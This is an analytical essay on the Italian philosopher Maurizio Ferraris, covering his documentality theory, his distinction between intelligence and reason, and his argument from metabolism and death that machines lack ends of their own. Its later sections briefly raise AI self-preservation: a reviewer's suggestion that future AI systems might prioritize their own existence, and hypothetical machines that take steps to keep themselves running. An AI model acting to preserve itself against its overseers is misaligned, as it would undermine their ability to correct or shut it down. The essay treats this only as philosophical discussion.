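# Maurizio Ferraris's claim that machines lack intentionality and ends of their own

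## Ferraris's starting point: documents, minds and what machines share with us

Maurizio Ferraris, born in 1956, is an Italian philosopher who teaches theoretical philosophy at the University of Turin and writes a column for the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. He studied in Turin under Gianni Vattimo and in Paris under Jacques Derrida, according to the European Graduate School's profile *Maurizio Ferraris*, and has published more than seventy books. In recent years he has argued that artificial intelligence will have no purposes of its own, however capable it becomes. In Ferraris's view, a machine can calculate and translate, but it does not want anything, because it is not alive. He makes the claim most plainly in *La pelle* ("The Skin", 2025), where he argues that computers do not live or die, feel no fear or boredom and, above all, do not want anything.

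Ferraris denies that machines have purposes, but unlike many philosophers who share this view, he holds that computers think and that even an abacus does. He also holds that much of what people value in their own minds is mechanical. He reached this position through a theory about debts, marriages and banknotes, and his later argument about machines is hard to follow without that theory.

### Documentality

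The theory belongs to social ontology, the branch of philosophy that asks what sort of thing a debt or a university is. Ferraris (2006), in *Ontologia sociale e Documentalità*, sorted objects into physical, ideal and social ones. Physical objects, such as mountains and chairs, exist in space and time whether or not anyone thinks of them. Ideal objects, such as numbers and theorems, exist on his view outside space and time. A social object, such as a marriage, begins on a certain date and takes up little more room than a sheet of paper. It could not exist without people, but no one can change it just by wishing to. Someone who privately decides to go to the cinema can drop the idea, but if a father has promised his son a film that evening, the promise remains even if he no longer feels like going.

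The American philosopher John Searle set out the leading account of such objects in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). His formula is "X counts as Y in C". For example, a piece of coloured paper (X) counts as a ten-euro note (Y) in the Europe of 2006 (C). It counts because of collective intentionality, a shared "we intend" among the members of a society. Ferraris's rival formula, developed at length in *Documentalità* (2009), is "Object = Inscribed Act". A social object is an act between at least two people that has left a record, on paper, in a computer file or merely in the memories of those present. He calls the theory documentality.

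Suppose Anna lends Bruno 1,000 euros until June, and he spends the money the same afternoon. Searle's formula requires a physical thing that counts as the debt, and it is hard to find one. The banknotes are in a shopkeeper's till, where they count as the shopkeeper's money. On Ferraris's account, the handing over of money against a promise to repay was an act that left a trace, perhaps a signed sheet or a line in a bank's database. The trace is physical enough, since a few molecules of ink can record a debt of any amount. The debt stands even if Bruno forgets it. Casetta, Kobau and Mosca point out in *Dalla Documentalità al nuovo realismo* (2012), their introduction to a journal issue on the book, that it stands even if he and Anna both wish it away, until they change the contract. But if every record and every memory of the loan disappeared, the debt would no longer exist.

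Ferraris (2018), in *Constitutive Rules*, added an argument from inflation. When a state prints too many banknotes, people become poorer, although no "we" intended that. This argument is weaker than the one from debts, because someone can hold that common acceptance makes a note money and still expect a glut of notes to lower what each one buys.

Documentality has its own problems, which Davies (2014) presses hard in *What Documents Cannot Do*. Many societies without writing have had marriages, boundaries and something like money. A document also can't make itself valid. For centuries the Roman Church relied on a deed in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope power over the western empire, but the deed was a forgery, as Lorenzo Valla argued in 1440. Davies says the deed was flawed because Constantine had made no such gift, and that this is a fact about what people did, which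 another document could not supply.

Ferraris accounts for societies without writing by counting memories, rituals and customs as inscriptions in a broad sense. Davies replies that this gives up the theory's best feature. Two people can inspect the same contract, but a trace in somebody's brain is private and belongs to no language whose rules could fix its meaning.

Davies seems to be right about the strong thesis, which holds that inscription explains everything social. Ferraris himself granted in 2018 that a recording can function only within a wider network of recordings, including those in people's minds. His later argument about machines needs only the weaker claim that records help to make minds, which is much easier to defend.

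### From the ledger to the mind

Ferraris holds that acts and recordings come first and meaning emerges from them. In his view, a person's intentions come from documents, through education and imitation, before any document expresses them. This reverses the usual view, in which meanings start in the head and people put them into words and then into writing. Ferraris calls that view "Pentecostal" because it treats meaning as if it had fallen from the sky ready-made.

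He had already developed much of this idea in *Anima e iPad* (2011), whose title means "Soul and iPad". According to Fabbrichesi's *Un commento al saggio di Maurizio Ferraris* (2012), the book takes almost literally the ancient comparison of the soul to a wax writing tablet. Ferraris argues there that holy books, good manners, contracts and promises shape human behaviour and make us the humans we are. Intentions are in texts long before they are in people's heads. The soul, which was supposed to set us apart from everything else, coincides with the automaton, the machine that runs by itself. Fabbrichesi, who thought little of Ferraris's realism about physical objects, agreed with nearly all of this.

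Ferraris admits that much of this is an old truism about culture. Nobody is born with views on money or table manners. It is less obvious how much of the mind's supposed superiority over machines remains once we take that truism seriously.

### The cashier and the scanner

In *Responsività*, Ferraris (2019) concluded that intelligence, which records, manipulates, calculates and repeats, is the part of a human being that is identical to the automaton. Anyone who looks to intelligence alone for the difference between people and machines will either make comparisons that are unflattering to people or claim an implausible exception for humans.

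Ferraris criticizes what he calls the myth of understanding, the idea that humans do something more than handle signs when they grasp what the signs mean. Descartes held a version of this idea, believing that human thought required a soul but that a cat chasing a mouse needed one no more than a clock does. Ferraris considers this view fatally flawed, because once Descartes allows that an automaton can imitate complex behaviour, he has no good way to rule out that other people are automata, or that he is one himself. Ferraris jokes that if Descartes had owned a mobile phone, after two or three messages it would have started completing "Ego cogito, ego sum" for him, and the result would have been a thought even though Descartes was not thinking it at that moment.

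Ferraris's main argument uses a supermarket example. When a scanner fails to read the barcode on a product, the cashier types in the number printed below it, and the price comes up. Ferraris thinks the cashier plainly understands the price no better than the scanner does when it reads a barcode successfully. One could as well say that the scanner does the more intellectual work, since it interprets a row of bars as a number, while the cashier only copies digits. The cashier is conscious and the scanner is not, but Ferraris attributes this to the cashier's having a body, senses, memories and presumably people to be fond of, and he sees no need for an extra faculty of understanding.

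The obvious objection is that Ferraris has picked a task in which the cashier barely has to think. If the till shows carrots at 400 euros a kilo, the cashier will stop, but a simple scanner will not. Ferraris addresses this with his next example, which is about reading. No thinking goes on when an eye picks out the random letters XCZW. None goes on when it runs over the word CASA ("house") either, which is why one can reach the end of an article without remembering a word of it. Thought begins at an obstacle, for instance when the reader finds COSA ("thing") where CASA should be and has to wonder which the author meant. Ferraris says that even this is a more complicated handling of signs, not the moment when mind enters.

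That is much harder to dismiss as an unfulfilled promise now than it was in 2019, because language models routinely catch such a misprint and supply the word the author probably wanted. The example shows that this kind of performance does not require whatever else human understanding may involve, but it cannot settle whether there is anything else.

The third example concerns reference. On a map of northern Italy, a small dot labelled "Como" refers to the city of Como. Ferraris argues that it does so without a little man behind the map who means it. In the same way, the letter C in a child's primer refers to *casa*, and a calculator that multiplies six by eight arrives at 48. A person who recites "six eights are forty-eight" is repeating a jingle from school but still means 48. The mind that gets from the word "Como" to the city acquired that ability from maps and primers, along with sticker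 albums, poems learned by heart and cartoons.

This is the least secure of the three. Somebody drew the map, and somebody else can read it. If no one had ever done either, it is not clear that the dot would refer to Como or to anything else. The year before, Ferraris had written in *Constitutive Rules* that written symbols need minds to acquire meaning, and that minds in turn need some form of fixation. Together, the two texts describe a loop in which minds and maps make each other. That position is sensible and removes the need for the little man, but it does not show that a map could refer to a city in a world without readers.

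### Being about something and wanting something

The Como example also shows that the word "intentionality" is ambiguous, and a reader who misses the ambiguity will misread most of what Ferraris says about machines.

In philosophy, "intentionality" normally means aboutness, the property that a belief or a sentence has of being about something. The belief that Como lies on a lake, for example, is about Como. In everyday speech, an intention is a purpose, such as going to Como. Something can have aboutness without having intentions in this everyday sense, as a map of Como does.

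Searle's case against computers, as Ferraris reported it in 2006, is that they lack the mind's capacity to refer to things in the world through its representations. On this view, a betting agency's computer does not really bet, and one computer cannot leave another an inheritance. Ferraris drew a similar line himself at the time, writing that subjects refer to objects and so have intentionality, while objects do not refer to subjects. By 2019 he had given up much of this position. If a dot on a map can refer to a city without a mind behind it, he has no reason to deny that a computer can refer to things too, and he does not seem to want to deny it.

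Ferraris denies that machines intend anything. He calls the mistake of attributing aims and desires to them the "intentionalist fallacy". In his view, desire, boredom, ambition and hope make no sense in a machine unless it is part of a living body. He assigns these purposes to reason, which he takes in Kant's sense as the faculty of setting ends, and he distinguishes reason from intelligence. He thinks debates about artificial intelligence go wrong because people confuse the two.

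Ferraris is not always consistent about understanding. In the same article that mocks the myth of understanding, he lists "comprehension" next to "intentionality" among the things that properly belong to reason. The most charitable reading is that he has moved understanding from the intellect to the body, where it depends on having needs and a stake in what happens. On that reading, an opponent would have to show that a machine can want something to refute his claim about purposes. It would not be enough to show that the machine handles signs spectacularly well, or that its words are about the world.

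### Mechanism and organism

Ferraris's theory of documents makes it harder for him than for Searle to deny that machines have intentionality. If inscriptions generate intentions, as *Anima e iPad* claims, then a machine full of inscriptions ought to be full of intentions, and today's language models, trained on a vast store of human writing, look like such machines. His way out, which he had already set out in 2018, is to require a living body as well as inscriptions. He wrote then that documents are sufficient for social reality and for the intentions in it, provided that there are also beings biologically identical to us, with sensibility and memory.

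Ferraris distinguishes humans from machines by contrasting organisms with mechanisms, rather than by appealing to intelligence. A mechanism is built to carry out repeatable operations and can be stopped and restarted. An organism is a living body that must take in energy to keep itself going and whose death is irreversible. Machines are only mechanisms, and non-human animals are only organisms. Humans are organisms that have equipped themselves with mechanisms, among which he counts language and culture as well as tools. He uses the term responsiveness (*responsività*) for the sensitivity that results when a living body is extended by such equipment.

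A hammer has an external purpose, which its maker or user gives it, while an organism has an internal purpose, which it has in itself. The distinction goes back to Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which contrasts a thing's usefulness for something else with the organisation of a living being, whose parts exist for one another and for the whole. In Kant's example, one wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, whereas the parts of a tree produce and maintain each other.

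Ferraris keeps Kant's distinction between internal and external purpose but reverses their ranking. He thinks Kant's idea of internal purpose is overstated. Strictly, it means that an organism has no end except its own survival, which is barely an end at all, and in this sense a human being serves no purpose. A machine has a solid purpose because it serves somebody. In his view, then, machines have external purposes but lack the internal one, thin as it is, which he regards as another name for the urgency of metabolism, the living body's need to keep taking in energy or die.

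## The argument from metabolism and death, 2018 to 2023

Ferraris first set out the argument from metabolism in 2018, in an afterword to the Italian edition of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's book on how minds evolved. He called the afterword "Responsività", reused the title for his 2019 article, and was still refining the argument in 2023. With its steps separated, it runs like this:

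1. An organism has to take in energy to keep itself going, and if it cannot, it dies.
2. Death is irreversible.
3. An organism therefore has needs that cannot wait.
4. The urgency of these needs gives its life a direction and makes it look ahead.
5. Ends arise from this direction. The organism wants food, for example, and fears what might kill it.
6. A machine can stop and later start again, so it has no such needs and no ends of its own.

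### Dennett, the thermostat and the newborn

Neither Ferraris nor Dennett believes in a special ingredient that makes human thought different in kind from a computer's, and Ferraris's barcode example could easily have been Dennett's. But they disagree about life. In 1907 the French philosopher Henri Bergson explained living things by a vital impulse, the *élan vital*. Ferraris reports that Dennett finds this idea as suspect as the special ingredient in thought. It is either a mystery or a tautology, because it says only that things live thanks to whatever makes them live.

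Ferraris thinks the vital impulse can have a sober meaning. In his view, the brain is alive and the computer is not, in the sense that the brain undergoes irreversible processes, while most of what happens in a computer is programmed and reversible.

Dennett never denied that brains die, but he and Ferraris disagree about whether this has anything to do with having purposes. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires to the extent that attributing them to it helps predict what it will do, and he counted even a thermostat as a limiting case. In *Archeologia dello spirito*, Ferraris (2023) argued that a thermostat has no intention, in the sense of a purpose, of regulating the temperature, whereas a newborn mammal intends to drink its mother's milk because it wants and needs it. Ferraris does not think that reliably reaching a goal is enough for intention. When AlphaGo, the program that beat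 the best human players of the board game Go, wins a match, it does not know that it is winning and takes no pleasure in the result.

In *Isteresi ed esteriorizzazione dell’umano*, Fossati Levi (2023) asked Ferraris directly why death should generate ends. In Italian the question is close to a pun, since *la fine* is the end of something and *il fine* is its purpose. Ferraris answered that metabolism forces every organism to look towards the future, if only to wonder where to have dinner tonight, whereas a mechanism can stay where it is for ever. He said that a computer with a flat battery switches off without suffering or fighting another computer for its battery.

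### Radios, banknotes and trout

In 2019 Ferraris answered the objection that computers, cars and hairdryers also take in energy and give off heat. He argued that organisms, unlike these machines, use energy to grow, and that they also reproduce and die. A radio does not grow when it is plugged in. A trout farmer can reasonably expect more trout, but nobody can expect banknotes left together to multiply. Banknotes left in a drawer for a year would also be unchanged, while trout left in a bucket would die. If a switched-off computer were buried next to a dead man in a dry, safe place, the computer would start up again a year later.

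Ferraris admitted in a parenthesis that neural networks and machine learning offer some analogy to growth. By 2023 he conceded much more, granting that organisms share both growth and reproduction with machines. When someone moves everything from an old phone to a new one, the machine makes a perfect copy of itself, and the copy needs no rearing or schooling. Biologists have also long described organisms in terms of codes and programs.

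This was honest of him, but it makes the whole argument depend on bodily need and death. In the 2023 article, the difference between an organism and a machine is essentially that a machine can be switched on and off many times, while an organism starts once and stops for good.

### Why there is no artificial reason

If ends come from need, only a being with needs can have reason, the faculty of setting ends. Ferraris therefore concludes that artificial intelligence is possible but that "artificial reason" is a contradiction in terms. He counts even an abacus or a set of written rules as artificial intelligence, so in his view people have always relied on it to help them decide, but they cannot hand the decision over to it.

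Ferraris borrows an example from Leibniz. One could describe the capture of a fortress by saying that a spark set off some gunpowder, which drove a hard and heavy body against the walls, but this would be odd because the besiegers fired in order to take the city. Ferraris thinks that a mechanism has only causes such as the spark, whereas an organism also acts for the sake of something. He finds the first hint of decision in boredom. In some experiments on free will, people have to press buttons quickly and without caring much. Ferraris is interested in the moment when a subject has had enough and stops, because a machine could have gone on more or less indefinitely.

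Ferraris also defines reason as mechanical intelligence embodied in an organism. By that definition, nobody could build artificial reason out of silicon, but only because of what the word means, so his claim about machines has to rest on the argument about metabolism. The 2023 article draws the same distinction in terms of character. Ferraris says that a computer isn't pretending to be intelligent when it gives Paris as the capital of France, but that it is pretending to have a character when it declares that it detests champagne.

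The most basic form of responsiveness is irritability, as in an itch, a cough or a reddened eye, and the most developed is reason. Machines are merely reactive, since they respond according to a program. Non-human animals are irritable, and some use tools, but only occasionally. Ferraris remarked to Fossati Levi that an ape will knock down fruit with a stick and then leave the stick under the tree, whereas humans keep it for next time.

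Ferraris wrote in 2019 that because machines have no responsiveness, nobody should expect any invention from them, and invention will never be automated. This inference was rash. Even if an invention is worth having only when somebody needs something, a person can supply the need and a machine the new idea, and this now happens regularly.

### A purpose that is barely a purpose

Ferraris attributes ends only to living things, not to machines, but he considers survival, the one end that metabolism provides, barely an end. He described it to Fossati Levi as the shadow of another purpose, since one is born only to die.

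In Ferraris's account, the ends that people care about come from a loop. An organism that pursues only its own survival makes tools, and every tool is for something. It also makes weddings, courts and universities, which Ferraris counts as tools. These then give the organism purposes it could never have found in itself, such as getting a degree. He likes to use the example of Rousseau's natural man, perfect and alone in his forest, who could not want to become an associate professor because there are no universities. Human beings, unlike lions, can ask what the point of it all is, because purposes that come from outside may fail or lose their meaning.

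In 2019 Ferraris still allowed that the survival of non-human animals gets its meaning from the continuation of the species. He withdrew this in 2023, arguing that treating a fox as a vehicle for its genes, as he takes Richard Dawkins to do, gives it an external purpose, as if somebody had built it. He compares this to the mistake of Voltaire's Pangloss, who thought that noses existed to carry spectacles.

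A more accurate version of his claim is that humans can want things because they have living bodies, but they get most of their particular purposes from society. This makes people awkwardly similar to machines, which also get their purposes from outside. Ferraris replies that an organism has intentions, whereas a mechanism only receives them, because a stopped mechanism can be repaired and an organism stops for good.

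But wanting is less closely connected to what people want than Ferraris suggests. People on hunger strike refuse food for a political aim, so an end that came from society can override the need that is supposed to drive it. Ferraris could answer that a hunger strike has its force only because the striker may die. That is true, but it shows only that people can risk more for an end because they can die, not that the end came from their mortality.

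### What death contributes

An irreversible end does not by itself give a thing purposes. A candle flame takes in fuel and air and keeps its shape, and once it goes out, that flame is gone for good. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) mentions flames and hurricanes as things that feed on a flow of energy without being alive, and people don't think either has purposes. Ferraris himself told Fossati Levi that the universe will also end and doesn't worry about it.

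Ferraris also appeals to struggle. He writes that archaeologists find a bronze buckle and a glass vase intact in a Mycenaean tomb where only bones remain of the body. On his account, the objects never fought to keep their form, while the body fought all its life and lost, and this is why it could once have hopes and fears. Struggle is a much better candidate than death for the source of ends. But if ends come from struggle, the argument depends on active self-maintenance, and irreversibility is only what follows when self-maintenance fails.

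A dried-out tardigrade, an animal about half a millimetre long, can almost stop its metabolism for years and restart it when it gets wet. It can switch off and on repeatedly, yet there is no reason to think that it pursues food any less keenly between these pauses. Ferraris knows of such cases and answers that every living thing eventually dies. But hard disks also eventually fail permanently, and someone can delete the only copy of a program. Switching off a computer is harmless largely because people keep backups and spare parts.

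Death helps explain hunger indirectly. Animals with little drive to eat left few descendants, so the animals alive today have strong appetites. Death is therefore part of how wanting evolved, but it need not be part of the wanting itself. A newborn that cries for milk presumably has no notion of dying. Ferraris agrees that hunger requires no such notion, but he still treats hunger as a reminder of death.

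If natural selection connected death with desire, something other than an organism might in principle go through a similar process. *Bachelor Machines* (Philosophy World Democracy, 2021) holds that an artificial mind comparable to a human one would have to enter an evolutionary process like that of life on earth.

### Other ways of having ends

Ferraris's conclusion about machines also requires metabolism to be the only source of ends, which he mostly takes for granted. Even if metabolism does give rise to ends, it doesn't follow that a thing without metabolism has none, just as it doesn't follow from birds flying by flapping their wings that aeroplanes can't fly.

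The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had made a stronger case in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A living cell must keep working to stay in existence, which Jonas calls its thermodynamic predicament. Jaeger explains that this predicament comes with "needful freedom", because a thing that keeps itself going also has some power to determine what it does. Jonas used this point against the feedback machines of his day, which exist whether they are running or at rest, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps going. This is the best reason so far for thinking that the off switch matters, although the dried tardigrade is a problem for Jonas too.

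The 2019 article contains almost the same pair of ideas, though its bibliography does not include Jonas. Ferraris writes that a living body is free from matter, since it keeps its form while matter passes through it, but also completely dependent on matter. He gives the freedom less weight because many machines also keep their form in use, and he bases his argument on the dependence.

Johannes Jaeger, who works at the University of Vienna, reached a similar conclusion from theoretical biology, independently of Ferraris. For Jaeger, ends come from self-manufacture. A cell makes its own proteins and fats. These fold and assemble properly only in the cell's regulated interior, and the cell also makes the membranes and transport proteins that regulate it. The cell's basic goal is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food therefore has an end of its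 own, even though it has no mind. An algorithm works towards a target that someone else provided, and Jaeger thinks this holds even when the target is as general as finding patterns in a vast body of text to complete sentences.

The candle flame is less of a problem for Jaeger's account than for Ferraris's, because a flame does not build the structures that keep it burning. But Jaeger also argued that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity or use common sense, and language models now do both routinely. This does not affect Ferraris's argument, because he grants machines as much intelligence as anyone likes.

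Both men seem to be right about self-preservation for the AI systems in general use. A language model can be stored, erased and reloaded without getting any worse, as Jaeger says of algorithms generally, and it doesn't have to do anything to maintain itself while in storage. But Jaeger's barrier applies to today's computers rather than to everything artificial. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production, and adds that a program that really produced itself would have to make its own hardware. If artificial general intelligence is ever created, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

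Ferraris's thermostat regulates a room. A robot that had to regulate its own charge, temperature and wear, and would break beyond repair if it failed, would be a harder case for him. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines along these lines from soft, vulnerable materials, and thought that something akin to feeling might result. Such a robot would have to take in energy to survive. If nobody had kept a copy of it, its destruction would be irreversible and its needs would be urgent. By Ferraris's own reasoning, it should then have ends of its own. He could deny this only by conceding that need and irreversible death are not enough to produce ends. If he accepts it, his claim holds only for the kind of machine that people usually build.

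Ferraris could say that a robot that can die is no longer a mechanism, since a mechanism is by definition something one can stop and restart. Esposito (2025), in *Homo ex Machina*, distinguishes anthropocentric from non-anthropocentric conceptions of the machine, and argues that the distinction is crucial to how people understand the differences between machines and organisms. Ferraris's conception looks anthropocentric, because for him a machine is something people have made for their own use. A robot that could die might fall outside his definition, but engineers would still have built it, and it would still have ends.

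Ferraris (2024), in *Intelligence as a human life form*, replies differently, calling any internal purpose in a machine a simulation that originates from human agency. The robot's flat battery, however, would be real. His reply now depends on where the machine's purposes came from and no longer on metabolism.

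## How machines depend on human purposes and human records, 2021 to 2025

From 2021 onwards, Ferraris put more emphasis on what machines get from people. People give machines their purposes, since a hammer or a search engine is for something only because somebody wants something done. People also supply the material for today's AI, which works on an enormous archive of what they have written, bought, looked up and clicked on. Ferraris often doesn't separate these two dependences, but they support different conclusions.

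### An intensive care unit without patients

Ferraris had already made the point about purposes in 2019. Citing *Filosofia dell'ingegneria* (2019) by the philosopher Enrico Terrone, he argued that if humanity disappeared, an automatic machine that carried on running would be useless and would therefore have lost its purpose. He thought this was as true of software and search engines as of hammers and nails. In his view, other animals could not replace us as users, because they fit their surroundings well enough to have no use for them.

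Ferraris (2022), in *Doc-Humanity*, the English edition of his book *Documanità* (2021), bases a theory of the economy on the claim that machines have no ends of their own. He asks whether an intensive care unit would be worth keeping in a world without people. In his view, machines can replace human beings in almost everything except consumption. A machine might write symphonies, but it could not enjoy them. He argues that all production is ultimately for consumption, so it would have no point if nobody needed anything. Ferraris (2023), in *WEBFARE*, a short manifesto, adds that a blackout does ChatGPT no harm, provided that some humans survive who want to use it when the electricity comes back. Ferraris (2023), in *L'animale interdisciplinare*, argues that a computer can no more wonder what the point of its work is than a Swiss army knife can, because its program has already assigned it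 a purpose.

"Purpose" here can mean either a thing's present usefulness to someone or what its maker intended it for. A Mycenaean buckle no longer fastens anyone's cloak, but archaeologists can still tell that it was made for fastening. In the second sense, the empty intensive care unit would still have a purpose, even though it would no longer be useful.

Ferraris's thought experiment concerns only external purposes, which unsurprisingly depend on people. Someone who believes that a machine could also have ends of its own would expect those ends to survive us. The thought experiment doesn't show that machines have no such ends, because it leaves them out.

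In *Doc-Humanity*, Ferraris also concludes that people are the masters of machines, because machines would be meaningless without human needs. This doesn't follow. A patient on a ventilator gives the machine its purpose but may be unable to control it, and a landmine can keep killing people long after the war that gave it a purpose. Ferraris says that a man held at gunpoint is a slave to the person holding the gun, not to the gun. That is a fair answer to people who blame technology for what other people do with it, but it doesn't apply to a landmine, which goes off without anyone operating it.

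### The archive

The dependence on records comes from a technical difference between analogue and digital media. In the analogue world people communicated first and recorded afterwards, if at all, whereas on the web recording comes first. Ferraris notes that the BBC routinely wiped its television archive until 1978. Someone who watches a film on an old television set leaves no trace, but when someone watches a video online, the platform records the time, the comments and the people who received the link. Ferraris calls this change the "documedia revolution" because it joins the growth of documents to media in which everyone can address everyone else. In his theory of documentality, documents make up social reality.

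Ferraris defines artificial intelligence in *Doc-Humanity* as the recording, archiving, profiling and reuse of human forms of life. In the article *Webfare* (2022), which shares its title with the manifesto, he explains that machines need the archive because they have to behave like people to replace them at work, and the internet is the great catalogue of how people behave. He values it more for acts than for opinions, because what people say about themselves is often insincere or wrong, whereas if the record shows that someone ordered a taxi, then they did.

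He later called these two kinds of record "semantic" and "syntactic" data. Ana Ilievska, who translated Ferraris's book *Webfare* (2024), illustrates the difference in her preface with Kant, who was famous for his punctual daily walks. Kant's books are semantic data. If he had carried a phone on these walks, it would have produced syntactic data, such as his exact route and number of steps.

Ferraris's emphasis on acts fits the systems that choose advertisements better than it fits language models, which learn mainly from what people have written. But his general claim holds for both, and it described the field well when he published it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

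But some AI systems don't learn from human records. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program that Ferraris discusses, learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human games. People still gave it the rules and the goal. Dependence on human records therefore results from how companies build most AI systems and could change, whereas a tool needs a user by definition.

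Dependence on records also cannot separate machines from people, because by Ferraris's own account human minds come from records too, through education and imitation. If a machine has no ends because its material came from an archive, the same ought to be true of a schoolchild. The archive does help to explain why a machine with no ends might talk as if it had some, since it is full of people saying that they are bored, hopeful or afraid.

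### Webfare

Ferraris uses machines' dependence on human records mainly to make a political argument. In *La pelle*, he compares computers' need for our input to a vampire's need for blood. He says the blood is ours and must return to us. He calls the means of returning it "webfare", a welfare system for the age of the web.

Ferraris starts from the claim that anything recorded has at least potential value, because companies can use it to predict demand, target advertising and automate work. He thinks any activity that produces value, even scrolling through a phone, counts as labour and deserves a return. Giacomini and Taddio (2021), in *Maurizio Ferraris. Documanità*, a sympathetic review, quote his claim that the user of a free online service is the producer, which reverses the familiar slogan that the user is the product. He likes to recall Keynes's prediction that automation would cut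 work to fifteen hours a week. He observes that many people now have no job, yet are busy for fifteen hours a day tapping at a screen and teaching machines about humanity.

Ferraris doesn't think taxing the platforms is enough. In the 2022 article he proposes intermediate bodies, which he later calls "Virtue Banks". They would use European data law to demand their members' data from the platforms, then interpret the data and sell them. The proceeds would go to people in need, including non-members, and would pay for consumption, education and invention. Ferraris wants need to replace merit as the basis for sharing wealth, because merit is hard to measure and depends heavily on luck, while a need such as thirst is indisputable. He also thinks webfare has an advantage over the old welfare state, which could only divide up existing wealth, because data about ordinary life are a kind of capital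 that did not exist twenty years earlier.

The University of Turin and the city's Politecnico now run a project to put the idea into practice. One of the project's pages, WEBFARE's *Your social value*, proposes using data to support health care and pensions. Ferraris gives the idea a more provocative name in his book *Digital Communism*. According to the notice for a December 2025 library event, published on WEBFARE's *Biennale dell'Economia Cooperativa. An interview with Tania Cerquitelli*, the problem it addresses is that the United States guarantees freedom but does not share out the value of data, while China shares it out but limits freedom.

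Ilievska introduces the book in her preface but has reservations about it. She warns that the mutual dependence Ferraris describes between people and machines implies a potentially destructive co-dependency, in which the race for resources leads to the neglect of environmental and political problems. She also points out that he assumes indefinite growth. Ferraris believes the remedy is more progress, pursued with awareness.

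The vampire image also obscures the fact that a platform can hand over a copy of someone's data and keep its own, whereas a vampire that returns blood no longer has it. A Virtue Bank would therefore be selling something that the richest potential buyers already have. It might find other customers, such as hospitals or smaller firms, or combine data that no single platform holds, but it is unclear how much they would pay.

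Webfare depends only on Ferraris's claim about human records. Someone could believe that machines have purposes of their own and still want platforms to pay for data. Nor does agreeing with Ferraris about machines commit anyone to webfare, since they could think that free maps and email are enough payment.

### An anonymous reviewer's objections

An anonymous reviewer challenged the contrast between human and machine purposes in 2024, and Ferraris printed the objections with his answers in "Intelligence as a human life form". The reviewer pointed out that humans can also be seen as tools, built by evolution to pass on genes, and that some sociologists define people by their function in society. Feelings could be a set of rules for avoiding danger and seeking pleasure, much like ChatGPT's rules against saying immoral things. The reviewer added that humans and AI systems both use tools and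 gather data, people through their senses and machines through cameras and texts from the internet. Future AI systems might also come to prioritize their own existence, which would amount to a kind of internal purpose.

Ferraris conceded almost all of this. He answered that people do receive many purposes from outside, but that they can also have an internal purpose, even without free will, because nobody manufactured them to meet a need. This is a good answer to the point about genes and social roles. But if having an external purpose doesn't prevent a human being from having an internal one, it shouldn't prevent a machine from having one either. Ferraris needs another reason why machines can have only external purposes.

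Ferraris argues that society adds a second nature to humans' first, biological one, but the first always prevails. A machine has nothing comparable and remains inert without human intervention. It can do many things on instruction, and even connect to other machines, but it never does so to meet its own needs.

The body limits what people can do, since it can end any project, but computers also have physical limits, such as overheating. If Ferraris means that biological needs always decide what people want, hunger strikers are a counterexample.

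Inertness is no longer a very clear difference either. AI agents now often work for hours after a single instruction, choosing the intermediate steps, and one program can start another. Ferraris could fairly reply that a person who wanted something started the chain, but that is again a point about where the machine's activity came from.

The same is true of his reply to the last objection, that an internal purpose in a machine is only a simulation originating in human agency. Dennett had considered a similar case in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to carry their hibernation capsule, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. The robot will have to make plans its builder could not foresee. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are merely borrowed from its builder, then ours are merely borrowed from our genes,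 which we carry and protect in much the same way.

Ferraris can answer Dennett that an engineer's purpose lies behind the robot's, whereas nobody's purpose lies behind ours, because genes do not want anything. But some organisms have designers too. Shepherds bred collies to round up sheep, and a collie that has never seen a farm may try to round up children. The dog itself has this urge, although the shepherds' purpose explains why. In 2010 the American biologist Craig Venter and his colleagues made a bacterium that ran on a genome they had assembled from chemicals. It feeds and divides like its natural relatives. By Ferraris's account of metabolism, it has an internal purpose, even though that purpose originated in human agency.

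If Ferraris accepts this, a purpose can come from human design without being a simulation. His reply to the reviewer then assumes what the reviewer asked him to show, that machines cannot have needs of their own. If he rejects it, he gives up the argument from metabolism.

The reply that a machine is only simulating works much better against a chatbot that says it is afraid of being switched off. The chatbot's training text contains many expressions of fear, so it could produce the sentence without being afraid, and "simulation" is a reasonable first guess. The word is less obviously right for a machine that takes steps to keep itself running. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated calculation of six times eight still gives 48. Ferraris would have to show that having a purpose is more like the storm than like the calculation.

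### Skin, will and writing

In *La pelle*, Ferraris approaches the same difference through the surface of the body, asking what a puppet would need to become a child. The skin of the title is the seat of sensitivity, but it is also what, as the saying goes, we want to sell as dearly as possible when our life is in danger. In 2023 he had amended the famous remark that the deepest thing in a human being is the skin, saying that the deepest thing is the interaction between the skin and a piece of equipment, such as a stick or a smartwatch.

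Ferraris gives touch a special place because it is the sense an animal can least do without. Following Aristotle, he observes that we can imagine a living thing without eyes or ears, but one without touch could burn to death without noticing. The Italian word for touch, *tatto*, also means tact, which he says only a person can have. He finds a similar double meaning in having an eye for something, or good taste. He thinks the senses acquire this second, cultural meaning through the tools and institutions to which the human body is always connected.

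In a friendly review, *Salvare la pelle*, the philosopher Riccardo Fedriga (2025) sets out the book's argument that the body's need to survive gives rise to will, and that thought begins because the body wants something. Thought then develops through writing, which people first used to help their memory and which later became the structure of knowledge itself. Ferraris calls this change an "exaptation", the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba's term for a trait that takes on a new function, as when feathers that kept an animal warm later helped it to fly. Fedriga explains that such a change needs an agent, and that a machine can only continue what someone else has begun.

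Engineers can already cover a robot with pressure sensors, but skin is not decisive, because Fedriga says that even an artificial skin would lack the need that drives an organism to survive and to choose. This repeats the argument from metabolism, and the robot that could break beyond repair is just as much of a problem for it.

The claim about beginnings is new, but it fits badly with *Anima e iPad*. If people get their intentions from texts, they too mostly continue what others began. Ferraris could say that a person at least has a reason to start writing, such as hunger or a debt. This would make sense of the claim, but it would again rest entirely on need.

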